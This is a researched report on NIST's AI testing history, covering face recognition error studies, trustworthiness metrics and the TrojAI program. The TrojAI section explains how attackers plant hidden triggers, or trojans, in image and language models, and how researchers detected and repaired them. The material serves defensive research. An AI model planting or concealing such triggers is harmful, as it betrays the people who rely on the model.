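# NIST's AI measurement mandate and programs before the 2023 AI Safety Institute

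## What is NIST, and why did measuring AI fall to it?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement laboratory. It is part of the Department of Commerce, has its main campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, and has no regulatory role. In the late 1960s, its staff began testing machines that match fingerprints. *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), NIST's draft plan for its work in this area, reports that the agency had by then run hundreds of tests on thousands of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In November 2023, the Department of Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test the most capable AI models.

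### A laboratory for measurement

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. American measurement was then "second-rate" compared with that of Britain and Germany, according to NIST (2009), and American industry competed at a disadvantage. The agency took its present name in 1988, when it also took on the job of helping companies develop and adopt new technology, according to IEEE's short profile, *NIST*. Sargent (2021), in a briefing for Congress titled *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*, still described the mandate as providing technical services that help US industry compete, with public safety as one of several things that good measurement supports.

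Much of NIST's daily work is calibration. A company that makes thermometers sends its best one to NIST, where staff compare it with the national standard and report how far off it reads. The company then checks its products against that thermometer. NIST also sells reference materials, which are samples whose contents its chemists have measured very carefully. One is peanut butter, which a food laboratory runs through its own instruments to see whether it gets the numbers on the certificate. NIST offers nearly 600 calibration services and over 1,100 reference materials (Szakal, 2026, *NIST Strategy Overview*).

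Testing an AI system uses the same idea. The tester runs the system on material with known answers, such as pairs of prints from the same finger, and reports the errors. The comparison is limited because fairness, unlike temperature, has no unit.

NIST's governing statute was broad enough to cover AI testing long before Congress wrote anything about AI. The agency's functions, listed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, include "methods for testing materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems". Another passage covers research on test methods for computers. Neither passage mentions AI, and Congress did not give NIST an explicit AI mandate until the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

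### No power to compel

That list of functions does not let NIST license products. Its authority to certify covers only measuring apparatus and reference materials. NIST cannot send inspectors into a company, force a developer to hand over a model, or block a release. Developers have taken part in its tests because they wanted the score, or because a funder or customer wanted it.

In 2014, Congress wrote limits on NIST's cybersecurity role into law. When NIST helps industry draw up guidance on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, its director may not require anyone to use particular products or solutions. Federal, state and local agencies may not use what companies tell NIST for that purpose to regulate them. These clauses do not cover AI, but they show how the agency relies on voluntary cooperation. Companies talk more freely to a laboratory that cannot punish them, but a company with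 something to hide can stay away.

NIST's documents can still become binding when a law or contract requires people to follow them. Federal agencies must by law follow its cybersecurity guidelines, as the website PolicyRisk notes, so they have to buy products that allow them to comply. The Defense Department also writes NIST's requirements for protecting sensitive information into its agreements with suppliers, and a supplier that ignores them is in breach.

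In a negligence case, where the question is usually whether the defendant took reasonable care, a widely used NIST guide can also serve as evidence of what a careful company does. Ohio's legislators went further in 2018 and gave companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programs follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Regulators rely on NIST when they explain their own rules. The federal health department, for example, cites NIST publications in its guidance on what counts as adequate encryption of patient records.

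A NIST guide remains advice unless an agency, buyer or judge adopts it. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary in this sense.

### Who ran the tests, and who paid

NIST has six research laboratories, and most AI testing took place in the Information Technology Laboratory. In 2024 the laboratory had 689 staff and a budget of about $180 million, according to the National Academies' *Overview of the Information Technology Laboratory* (2025). Of the staff, 393 were federal employees, and the rest were contractors, guest researchers, students and others. In late 2026 the laboratory's web page, *Information Technology Laboratory*, listed "super intelligence (SI)" among its fields and still described its role as non-regulatory.

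This laboratory's Information Access Division ran most of the AI tests. Its Image Group works on fingerprints, faces, irises and tattoos, according to NIST's *Information Access Division Groups*. The Retrieval Group ran the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of search systems, and the Multimodal Information Group tested speech recognition and machine translation. A fourth group studied how people use technology. Some AI work took place outside the division. The Software and Systems Division, for example, studied "trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training.

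In the National Academies' *Information Access Division* (2021), a panel of outside experts called the division's search and biometric tests the best in the world. The panel also found the staff "spread thin", with more requests than they could take on. Much of the division's money came from other government agencies, which made it risky to hire permanent employees. That funding probably also shaped what NIST tested, since many of the tests involved fingerprints, faces, phone calls and foreign languages, which seem to fit the needs of police, border and intelligence agencies.

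The panel's sharpest criticism was that the division wrote its technical reports for researchers who build the technology, and that policymakers who had to interpret the reports often misunderstood them. This is a serious weakness for an agency that can influence others only by publishing information.

Congress funds NIST in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits spending on a program, usually up to a limit. An appropriation is a later law that provides the money. NIST gets its appropriation each year in the act described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Congress can authorize a large sum for a program and then appropriate nothing for it. The president's budget request is only a proposal. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, compared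 with the $1,847.1 million Congress provided for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $663 million of the 2026 money was for one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen.

AI is a small part of the total, with 93 of 2,729 positions and $56 million in 2026, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. About $11 million of this went to the former AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, as FedScoop reported. The administration asked for $16 million more for the center, which NIST estimated would allow eight published reports on leading models in 2027 instead of four. NIST as a whole has lost more than 700 jobs since the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop (2026).

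### The vocabulary of testing

A school spelling test has most of the parts of an AI test. The teacher reads out fifty words, the pupils write them down without dictionaries, and the teacher marks the papers and compares the results. The whole process is an evaluation, which NIST's 2021 draft defined as a complete set of experiments, including the documentation, data, metrics, procedure, results and analysis.

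A metric is a rule for turning answers into a number, such as the share of words a pupil spells correctly. Suppose Anna and Ben take a 50-word spelling test. Anna gets one letter wrong in each of five words, while Ben gets four letters wrong in each of three words. Ben does better by share of words correct, with 94% to Anna's 90%, but Anna does better by number of wrong letters, with 5 to Ben's 12. Both metrics are valid, but they measure different things, so the choice of metric partly determines who wins.

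A benchmark is a fixed set of test material with a scoring rule, which anyone can reuse. If other schools adopt the same fifty words and mark them the same way, their pupils' scores can be compared. But a pupil who has seen the list can memorise it, and the score then reflects memory more than spelling. Similarly, AI developers can train a system on a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident. Evaluators who want to prevent this keep their test material secret and call it sequestered data.

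A testbed is the set of computers, software, data and staff that a laboratory keeps for running repeated tests. By 2021 NIST was building a software testbed for machine learning experiments, initially to study security, and had released the code to the public.

Most systems that NIST tested before 2023 did one job. For a fingerprint matcher, for example, a tester can write out the right answers in advance. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating it and writing a computer program. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is far behind today. Nobody can write one complete answer key for models like these. NIST said in 2021 that it did not think any single meaningful metric or evaluation could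 cover all of AI, and it planned to concentrate on the uses where the need for measurement was greatest.

### Why measure before making rules?

A rule that requires systems to be fair or safe needs an agreed way to tell whether a system complies. Suppose a law requires face recognition to be fair to men and women, and a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons among men and twice in 10,000 among women. Whether a tester finds that the system breaks the law depends on whether fairness concerns wrong matches or missed ones, which photographs the tester uses, and how large the test is. With 10,000 comparisons for each sex, the tester would expect one error among men and two among women, a gap that luck could easily produce. With a million independent comparisons for each, the tester would expect 100 and 200, a gap that luck could not plausibly explain.

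Until someone settles these points, a company and an inspector can both run honest tests and reach opposite conclusions. A measurement laboratory can settle most of them, but legislators and regulators have to decide how large a gap the law should tolerate, because no experiment shows how much unfairness is acceptable.

In 2021, NIST made this case in practical terms. It said organisations were using AI in ways that affected people's lives, often without measuring important properties of the systems. Some had spent money and effort on a system, then shelved it when they saw signs of trouble. According to NIST, to measure a property such as bias or privacy, researchers must either express it mathematically or devise another explicit test. Safety was especially hard to measure because people use the word in so many ways.

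Measurement has to come before regulation mainly where a rule sets a pass mark. Courts have judged "reasonable care" for generations without a number for it, and governments banned discrimination in hiring and lending before anyone had agreed on a metric for algorithmic bias. Legislators can also require companies to keep records or report accidents without first defining safety. In such cases, "we cannot measure it yet" may be a reason for research or an excuse for delay, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

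NIST was still the natural choice among federal agencies to develop the tests. It had statutory language that supported the role, test data it could keep secret, and other agencies that already paid it for this kind of work. It also helped that NIST could not fine companies, so they had less to fear from being tested.

### From fingerprints to the institute

NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. In the 1980s it formed a Speech Group, which its current Multimedia Language Technologies Group grew out of. TREC began in 1992, a continuing series of speaker recognition tests in 1996, and the Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000. In December 2019 NIST published a study of how the errors of face recognition algorithms differ between demographic groups. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January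 2021 as part of a large defence bill. NIST released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, and the Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute that November.

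## What did the face recognition tests find, and what did they change?

The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) is probably NIST's best-known AI test, and later proposals for testing language models followed its example. NIST uses it to measure how often software makes mistakes when comparing photographs of faces. In 2023 NIST split the test into two programs, described in its *Face Technology Evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that checks identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other tasks, such as estimating a person's age.

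### From a Pentagon program to a standing test

In the early 1990s, the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office set up the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) research program. It gave researchers a shared database of faces, and its first tests used only a few hundred images. NIST ran the first FRVT in 2000. Jonathon Phillips, an engineer, began evaluating face recognition systems in the early 1990s and later ran NIST's tests, according to Route Fifty's *Who is It?* By his account, the best systems in 2000 were about 98% accurate on photographs taken minutes apart, but only 65% on photographs taken 18 months apart.

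After the attacks of September 2001, Congress wanted biometric checks at the border. The USA PATRIOT Act required NIST to measure how accurate the technologies were, and NIST ran the 2002 test in response. Fourteen companies entered, and NIST staff ran their products in July and August at a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia. The largest part of the test used 121,589 images of 37,437 people, according to Route Fifty's *NIST rates facial recognition systems* (2003). The images came from Mexican visa applications, and matching each one against every other took about 15 billion comparisons. Phillips had said his team would not write a buyer's guide, but when the results came out, the trade press reported which three companies had the most reliable software.

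For the next round, NIST gave developers a large set of practice images in 2005 and challenged them to cut errors tenfold. In 2006, it tested their software on 50,000 images the developers had not seen. Phillips compared the challenge to homework and the evaluation to an exam in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007).

Jackson also gives the error rates since 1993, for systems set to accept one impostor in 1,000. The one algorithm that entered in 1993 wrongly rejected 79 of every 100 genuine pairs. The figure fell to 54 in 1997 and 20 in 2002, and four algorithms met the 2006 goal of no more than 2. The photographs changed from test to test, so these figures are only a rough guide to progress. Since 2017 NIST has tested continuously and published new results about once a month.

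### How the test runs

A developer who wants a score sends NIST its software. Entry is free and open to developers in any country (Hanaoka 2025, *FATE*). NIST staff run the software on the agency's own computers and record its outputs without examining how it works, which protects the developer's trade secrets.

The photographs come from government files, such as visa applications and police mugshots, and NIST keeps them secret from developers. Companies enter the test voluntarily, but those that do must let NIST publish their results, including bad scores, and NIST identifies each company by name.

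*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes some precautions against cheating. Testers should mix pairs of photographs of the same person with pairs of different people in random order, so that the software cannot predict which kind comes next. If the software fails to process a photograph, NIST scores that comparison as zero, so a developer cannot improve its results by skipping difficult faces.

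Many of the submitted algorithms are prototypes not yet for sale. NIST does not retrain or adjust them, because customers usually run such software without modifying it.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. The owner of the system chooses a threshold, and the system treats any score at or above it as a match. Two things can go wrong:

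- The **false match rate** is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. A false match is a kind of false positive.
- The **false non-match rate** is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below the threshold. A false non-match is a kind of false negative.

A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. When someone unlocks a phone, a false match lets a stranger in, while a false non-match is usually a nuisance because the owner can try again.

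Most systems use one threshold for everybody because they cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. Suppose a threshold gives one false match per 10,000 comparisons between strangers in group A and one per 100 in group B. In a million comparisons for each group, the system wrongly matches 100 pairs in group A and 10,000 in group B. The owner could raise the threshold until group B also had only 100 false matches, but the system would then reject more genuine pairs in both groups.

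According to Grother and colleagues, most academic studies had missed this problem because they compared groups' false non-match rates at the same false match rate. In practice, that means giving each group its own threshold, which hides any difference in false matches.

Small error rates add up when software searches a whole database for one face. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men, and the software never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database then returns a false match about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man.

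### The December 2019 study

Grother and colleagues measured these differences in 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, portraits from immigration benefit applications, visa photographs and border-crossing photographs. The mugshots were labeled with each person's race. For the other sets the team had only country of birth, so it used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration and treated birthplace as a rough substitute for race.

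The team also changed how it paired strangers. Earlier tests had often paired them at random, which produced many pairs that software can easily tell apart, such as a young man and an old woman. A real impostor would more likely use the passport of someone of the same sex and a similar age and origin. With one algorithm the team used as an illustration, pairing people this way raised the false match rate more than tenfold within each country.

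In one experiment, the team compared about 442,000 application portraits with a similar number of portraits of other people, making 195 billion comparisons. It used a separate set of mugshots to set each algorithm's threshold to allow 30 false matches per million comparisons. When one algorithm, used as an illustration, compared people of the same sex and country, it made 46 false matches per million comparisons for Polish faces and 2,400 per million for Vietnamese faces.

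Across the study, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With the application portraits, rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, but the team did not investigate causes.

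False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and the pattern depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, black people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others.

Some search algorithms, from six developers including Idemia and NEC, had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. NEC's was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. Large differences are therefore not inherent in the technology. Many other search algorithms did have them, and NIST highlighted higher false positive rates for African American women in a test on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. The team did not average results across algorithms because a customer normally uses only one. It advised owners to find out how their own algorithm performs, preferably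 on their own photographs.

### What *Gender Shades* tested

People often cite the NIST study together with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an earlier audit of three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The systems came from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

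A gender classifier takes one photograph and assigns a gender label, while a recognition system compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. Grother and colleagues complained that people had used the audit to condemn face recognition, which the audit had not tested. The 34.7% figure does not measure how often police software identifies the wrong person.

NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects called the Gender Shades audit a cautionary tale because it showed that a person's demographic group can greatly affect how well software processes their face, and that performance varies widely between companies. NIST's own tests found the same two problems in face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru's broader worry was justified, even though many people misused the error rate they reported.

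### How the security industry read the results

*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a 2020 paper by Parker for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, argued that the technology worked far better across groups than the press had suggested. It also argued that large ratios between groups can hide low error rates. Only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the mugshot tests. One algorithm that NIST used as an example had a rate of 0.1% for black women, which was ten times its rate for white men but still only one in 1,000.

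That argument works for unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison, but it is much weaker for searches, where the software may make many. If the false match rate is one in 1,000, and the software compares a black woman who is not in a database with each of 1,000 black women who are, the search would produce about one false match on average. NIST gives essentially this answer to people who responded to the 2019 study with "so what?"

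Parker also quotes the study as finding that demographic differences were "much smaller" than the *Gender Shades* figures. The page Parker cites is in the chapter on false negatives, where the differences were small, but the study's main finding was about false positives.

The industry had better points. Parker notes that the six developers with no detectable differences included current suppliers to the FBI and to US Customs and Border Protection. This is reassuring, although an agency may not be running the same version that its supplier sent to NIST. Parker also found that one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia but only 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. This is odd because, according to Parker, Ethiopia's largest ethnic groups are closely related to Somalis. Labelling errors or different cameras might explain part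 of such a gap, but they would not obviously explain the fiftyfold gap between Polish and Vietnamese faces.

Police searches are harder to judge. Investigators often set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, which a person then reviews. Grother and colleagues agreed with the industry that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate do not matter in this case, because every search returns the same number of faces. The outcome depends on the reviewer, and they cited evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces.

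The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* names three black men, including Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested in cases where face recognition played some part. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" for Williams's arrest. These cases contradict Parker's claim that US police had used the technology for over a decade without any example of its contributing to a mistaken arrest. Police forces publish so little data that nobody can tell how common such cases are.

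### Official photographs and the street

Other critics said that NIST's photographs were too good. Visa applicants face the camera in decent light, unlike people walking past a shop camera. NIST used no surveillance video or images from the internet in the 2019 study.

In slides updated in December 2025, NIST conceded that it does not have photographs with every kind of defect, but said that the large differences in false positives appear even in good photographs. Poor photographs may make those differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm, and NIST said that researchers did not yet fully understand this effect. Poor photographs do increase false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin.

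This is good evidence that the differences would persist in better tests, but it doesn't show how often systems fail in the street. Results from April 2023, summarised by the Bipartisan Policy Center, suggest that the gap between accuracy in tests and in the street can be large. When NIST compared carefully posed photographs with visa photographs, 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate, but none reached that level when it compared unposed photographs with pictures from a kiosk.

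The Department of Homeland Security uses volunteers to test whole systems, including cameras. In its 2022 trial, 575 people walked through in small groups. The best system correctly identified 97.4% of them, the median system 93%, and the worst about 60%. The department attributed about 97% of the errors to the cameras and 3% to the recognition algorithms, so a test of algorithms alone would have missed nearly all of them.

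Even these trials take place in a test facility. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, no independent body tests systems in a wide range of real settings and publishes the results. Problems at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came to light through an enforcement case. The Federal Trade Commission reported that the chain's face recognition system had produced thousands of false matches, and in December 2023 it banned the company from using such technology for five years.

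### What the tests changed

Face recognition became much more accurate while NIST was testing it. Parker notes that NIST found in 2018 that the software was at least 20 times more accurate than in 2014. Grother illustrates the change with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily.

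The tests probably deserve only part of the credit for the gains. Grother and colleagues themselves attributed them to well-funded research on neural networks, free software, large collections of labelled faces and faster chips. Companies would have had most of these without NIST. The case for NIST's influence is stronger for the years around 2005, when it gave developers data and a target that several of them met.

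The demographic results show that what a test rewards affects what developers improve. In 2017, NIST began giving developers figures on demographic differences, hoping they would fix the differences. Two years later, Grother and colleagues could say only that this "may have happened in some cases". Developers mainly wanted to reduce false negatives overall. The team therefore planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates.

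Some companies started to compete on fairness. In 2022 Idemia advertised that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. NIST now says that some developers have addressed the differences since 2019. The *Gender Shades* audit offers clearer evidence that naming companies works. In a 2019 follow-up audit, Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

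The tests' effect on purchasing is harder to establish. NIST runs them partly to help government agencies decide where and how to use the technology. Some large agencies do buy from companies with good scores, but those companies might have won the contracts anyway.

Legislation influenced the tests more clearly than the tests influenced legislation, since Congress ordered the 2002 test. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever formally specified how large a demographic difference was acceptable in any use of biometrics. Regulators therefore had no set limit to enforce.

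NIST has had a clearer effect on technical standards. In 2022 it published a report on ways to summarise demographic differences in a single number. The 2024 international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires two of the measures from that report. One compares the worst group's error rate with a kind of average across all groups. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A buyer can use both to see how uneven the errors are, but neither sets a limit on how uneven they may be.

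### Testing in 2025 and 2026

NIST closed its face and iris tests in August 2025 to install new computers and datasets, and planned to reopen them on 8 September, according to Biometric Update (2025). Biometric Update reported that by March 2026, the FRTE results for one-to-one comparison covered more than 350 algorithms, with Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the leaders. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the May 2026 FATE results, the newest age estimation software had lower average errors and smaller demographic gaps than before.

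NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates across 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex. These rates can still differ greatly between groups. For one algorithm in NIST's December 2025 slides, the rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

Search algorithms also vary widely in how much their false alarm rates differ between groups. One produced about 200 times as many false alarms per search for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of the gap arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a mistake. On the same database, another algorithm's false alarm rate for every group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women.

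## How did NIST try to measure more than accuracy?

Through 2019, most of NIST's AI tests measured how often a system was right and how much its accuracy fell in harder conditions, such as noisy recordings. The December 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition was one of the few exceptions. Over the next three years, NIST set out to measure more properties, which it grouped under "trustworthiness". In its 2021 draft plan, NIST listed accuracy, mitigated bias, explainability, privacy, security and resilience, reliability, robustness and safety, and said there might be others. AI researchers had traditionally treated several of these as outside their field.

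NIST held workshops on trustworthiness and bias in August 2020 and on explainability in January 2021. It held another on AI measurement and evaluation on 15–17 June 2021 and sent participants the draft plan beforehand. By March 2022 it had published guidance on bias and a first draft of the AI Risk Management Framework. Much of this work produced only definitions, though some produced scores for real systems.

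### The 2021 plan

The plan had four objectives. NIST would study metrics and measurement methods for each property, along with the datasets they need. It would help others measure AI by running evaluations and publishing software and guidance. It would contribute to voluntary technical standards, and it would build a community of people who work on AI measurement.

The plan's glossary distinguishes a metric from a measurement method. A metric can turn a system's outputs into numbers or sort them into categories, while a measurement method is a formally described process for taking a measurement. In the spelling test, the rule that the teacher reads each word only once is part of the method. People can agree on one and not the other. For example, two laboratories might both count a chatbot's harmful answers but get different totals because they asked it different questions.

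NIST ruled out a single metric for all of AI, and it likewise called trustworthiness complex and contextual. Trustworthiness has several parts, and how much each part matters depends on where people use the system. For example, privacy matters more in software that reads medical records than in software that sorts screws. NIST also separated trustworthiness from "user trust", since people can trust a system that does not deserve it.

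Two of the planned projects were meant to turn these ideas into routine tests. One was an AI Trustworthiness Conference (TRUC), modelled on TREC, the yearly test of search systems. Researchers from companies, universities and government would use common data and metrics, then meet at a workshop to compare experiences. The other was a handbook of reproducible case studies that outsiders could help write and update.

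### TrojAI, a test with planted faults

NIST's most elaborate test was for security. NIST illustrates trojans, the hidden behaviours that attackers plant in models, with software that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem. But when someone sticks a yellow square, called the trigger, on a real stop sign, the model reads the sign as a speed limit sign.

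In February 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a program called TrojAI to find such trojans. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations buy or download a model without seeing how its developer trained it. NIST helped build the test models and ran the scoring.

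NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes the first round, in which research teams received 1,000 models that classified invented traffic signs with more than 99% accuracy. Half of the models contained a trojan, and NIST told the teams which ones. The triggers were single-coloured polygons with three to 12 sides, covering roughly 6% or 20% of the sign. The teams used these models to build detectors, programs that estimate the probability that a model contains a trojan. They sent the detectors to NIST, which ran them offline on 100 models the teams had never seen.

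Because of a software bug, four of the 1,000 training models and two of the 100 test models were labeled "poisoned" but had no trigger. NIST varied the size of the trigger, the share of poisoned pictures and the type of model to learn what makes a trojan hard to find, but none of the three predicted the difficulty.

Later rounds covered software that answers questions, detects malware or plays simple games, and large language models were added in 2024. The organisers also gave teams fewer examples to learn from, because a real buyer would rarely have hundreds. Some rounds provided only one clean model and one poisoned model.

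### How the choice of metric changed the contest

At first, TrojAI ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, a metric that rewards confidence in correct answers and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. If *p* is the probability a detector gave to the correct answer for a model, the penalty for that model is −ln *p*, and the final score is the average penalty. A detector that always assigns a probability of 50% scores 0.69. To pass the first round, a team had to score below half of that, 0.3465.

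Suppose two detectors each examine ten models, and both get the same nine right and the same one wrong. The first is 99% sure of every answer, and the second is 85% sure. The first scores 0.47 and fails, because its one confident mistake adds 4.6 to its total before averaging. The second scores 0.34 and passes, although both would give a buyer the same yes-or-no answers.

Several teams passed the first round within months. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reported that one of them, IceTorch, scored 0.225 on another set of models that NIST had held back. But teams were spending much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels, and they learned to cap the probabilities to avoid heavy penalties.

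The program therefore switched to a metric called ROC-AUC. It equals the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen poisoned model than to a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This removed the reward for adjusting confidence. It also made the results less informative for someone checking a single model, who has no others to rank it against and needs to know what detector score should cause alarm.

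### What the TrojAI teams could find

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model, without running it. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judged it arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

Results varied greatly with the task. One team's weight analysis reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds but only 0.72 in a third. It reached 0.95 on a language task and 0.75 on object detection in images. The team also found that larger models were harder to check when the data and type of trigger were held fixed. It argues that a trojan is easier to hide in a large model because many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect.

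In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0. The triggers in that round were fixed phrases that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst score fell to roughly chance. Such a trigger may still be enough for an attacker who can try it many times. Weaker triggers had mattered less in an earlier round on question answering, where scores typically fell by less than 0.05.

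Even a clean model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign that the picture shows a cow. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger. These "natural trojans", as Reese and colleagues call them, led to false alarms. They also make it less clear what the test measures, since a detector that flags a clean model with a dangerous flaw is wrong according to the answer key but may have given the model's owner a useful warning.

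In later rounds, teams also tried to repair poisoned models. The program scored them on "fidelity", which multiplies the proportion of the trojan's effect that the repair removed by the proportion of the model's normal ability that survived:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × ability after ÷ ability before

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 40%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test drops from 60 to 57, fidelity is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The best result listed for language models was 0.52. Completely removing triggers remains an unsolved problem, and nobody can be certain that a repaired model has none left.

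The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" because attackers can replace fixed trigger phrases with far subtler triggers, such as an abstract topic or the course of a conversation. Those perfect scores therefore don't show that anyone can reliably find trojans in the models people use today. TrojAI also left out models with more than about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), advanced reasoning models and AI agents.

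### Other properties with a score

Differential privacy is an unusually exact definition of privacy. A method that adds random noise to published statistics meets it if removing any one person's record from the database changes the probability of any possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. NIST's Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge, which began in 2018, asked contestants for ways to remove identities from data while keeping the data useful for analysis. Someone still has to decide how small ε should be for, say, hospital records, because the definition does not specify a value.

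NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)* describes a Fair Ranking test, begun in 2019, that scores search systems on fairness to the people whose documents they rank, a group most search tests ignore. A search engine that always puts the same group's pages on top may please its users while hardly anyone sees the other pages. In 2021, the test used Wikimedia articles in need of editing, and systems scored well if they gave articles about different groups fair exposure to editors.

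TREC also began a Health Misinformation test in 2019. Older tests treated all unhelpful pages alike, but this one penalised pages that answered the user's question wrongly more heavily than off-topic pages. The organisers chose consumer health because medicine has authoritative answers to mark against and plenty of false ones to find.

NIST's yearly Media Forensics Challenge tested software that analyses images and video for signs of manipulation. It was closer to the older accuracy tests, since it measured how well AI could help people decide whether to trust a picture and revealed little about the AI's own trustworthiness.

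### Properties with only a vocabulary

For some properties, NIST mainly produced terms and definitions. In security, it did this alongside TrojAI. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft from NIST and the research organisation MITRE, set out to give researchers and companies common names for attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) was a new draft that replaced it. The current version, published under the same title (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), was written in part by staff of the American and British government AI institutes.

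Measurement can require agreed terms. TrojAI's organisers had to distinguish trojans from ordinary mistakes, and from inputs that fool a model nobody has tampered with, before they could label any test models. But buyers cannot use a taxonomy to determine whether one product is harder to attack than another.

NIST's security testbed, Dioptra, was meant to help people run such comparisons themselves. As Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*, researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. For instance, they could keep the model and attack the same and change only the defence, to see how much it helps. The results therefore depend on which tests users choose to run. NIST was already pointing people to the code in 2021, but a spokesperson said the software stayed in a "pre-release" state until 26 July 2024, according to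 SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* now presents it as a tool for assessing trustworthiness in general.

NIST published a draft of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in August 2020. Its first author was Jonathon Phillips, who had run the early face recognition tests. Two of the four principles call for metrics. One is that an explanation should be "meaningful", or understandable to the person receiving it. The other is that it should accurately reflect how the system reached its output.

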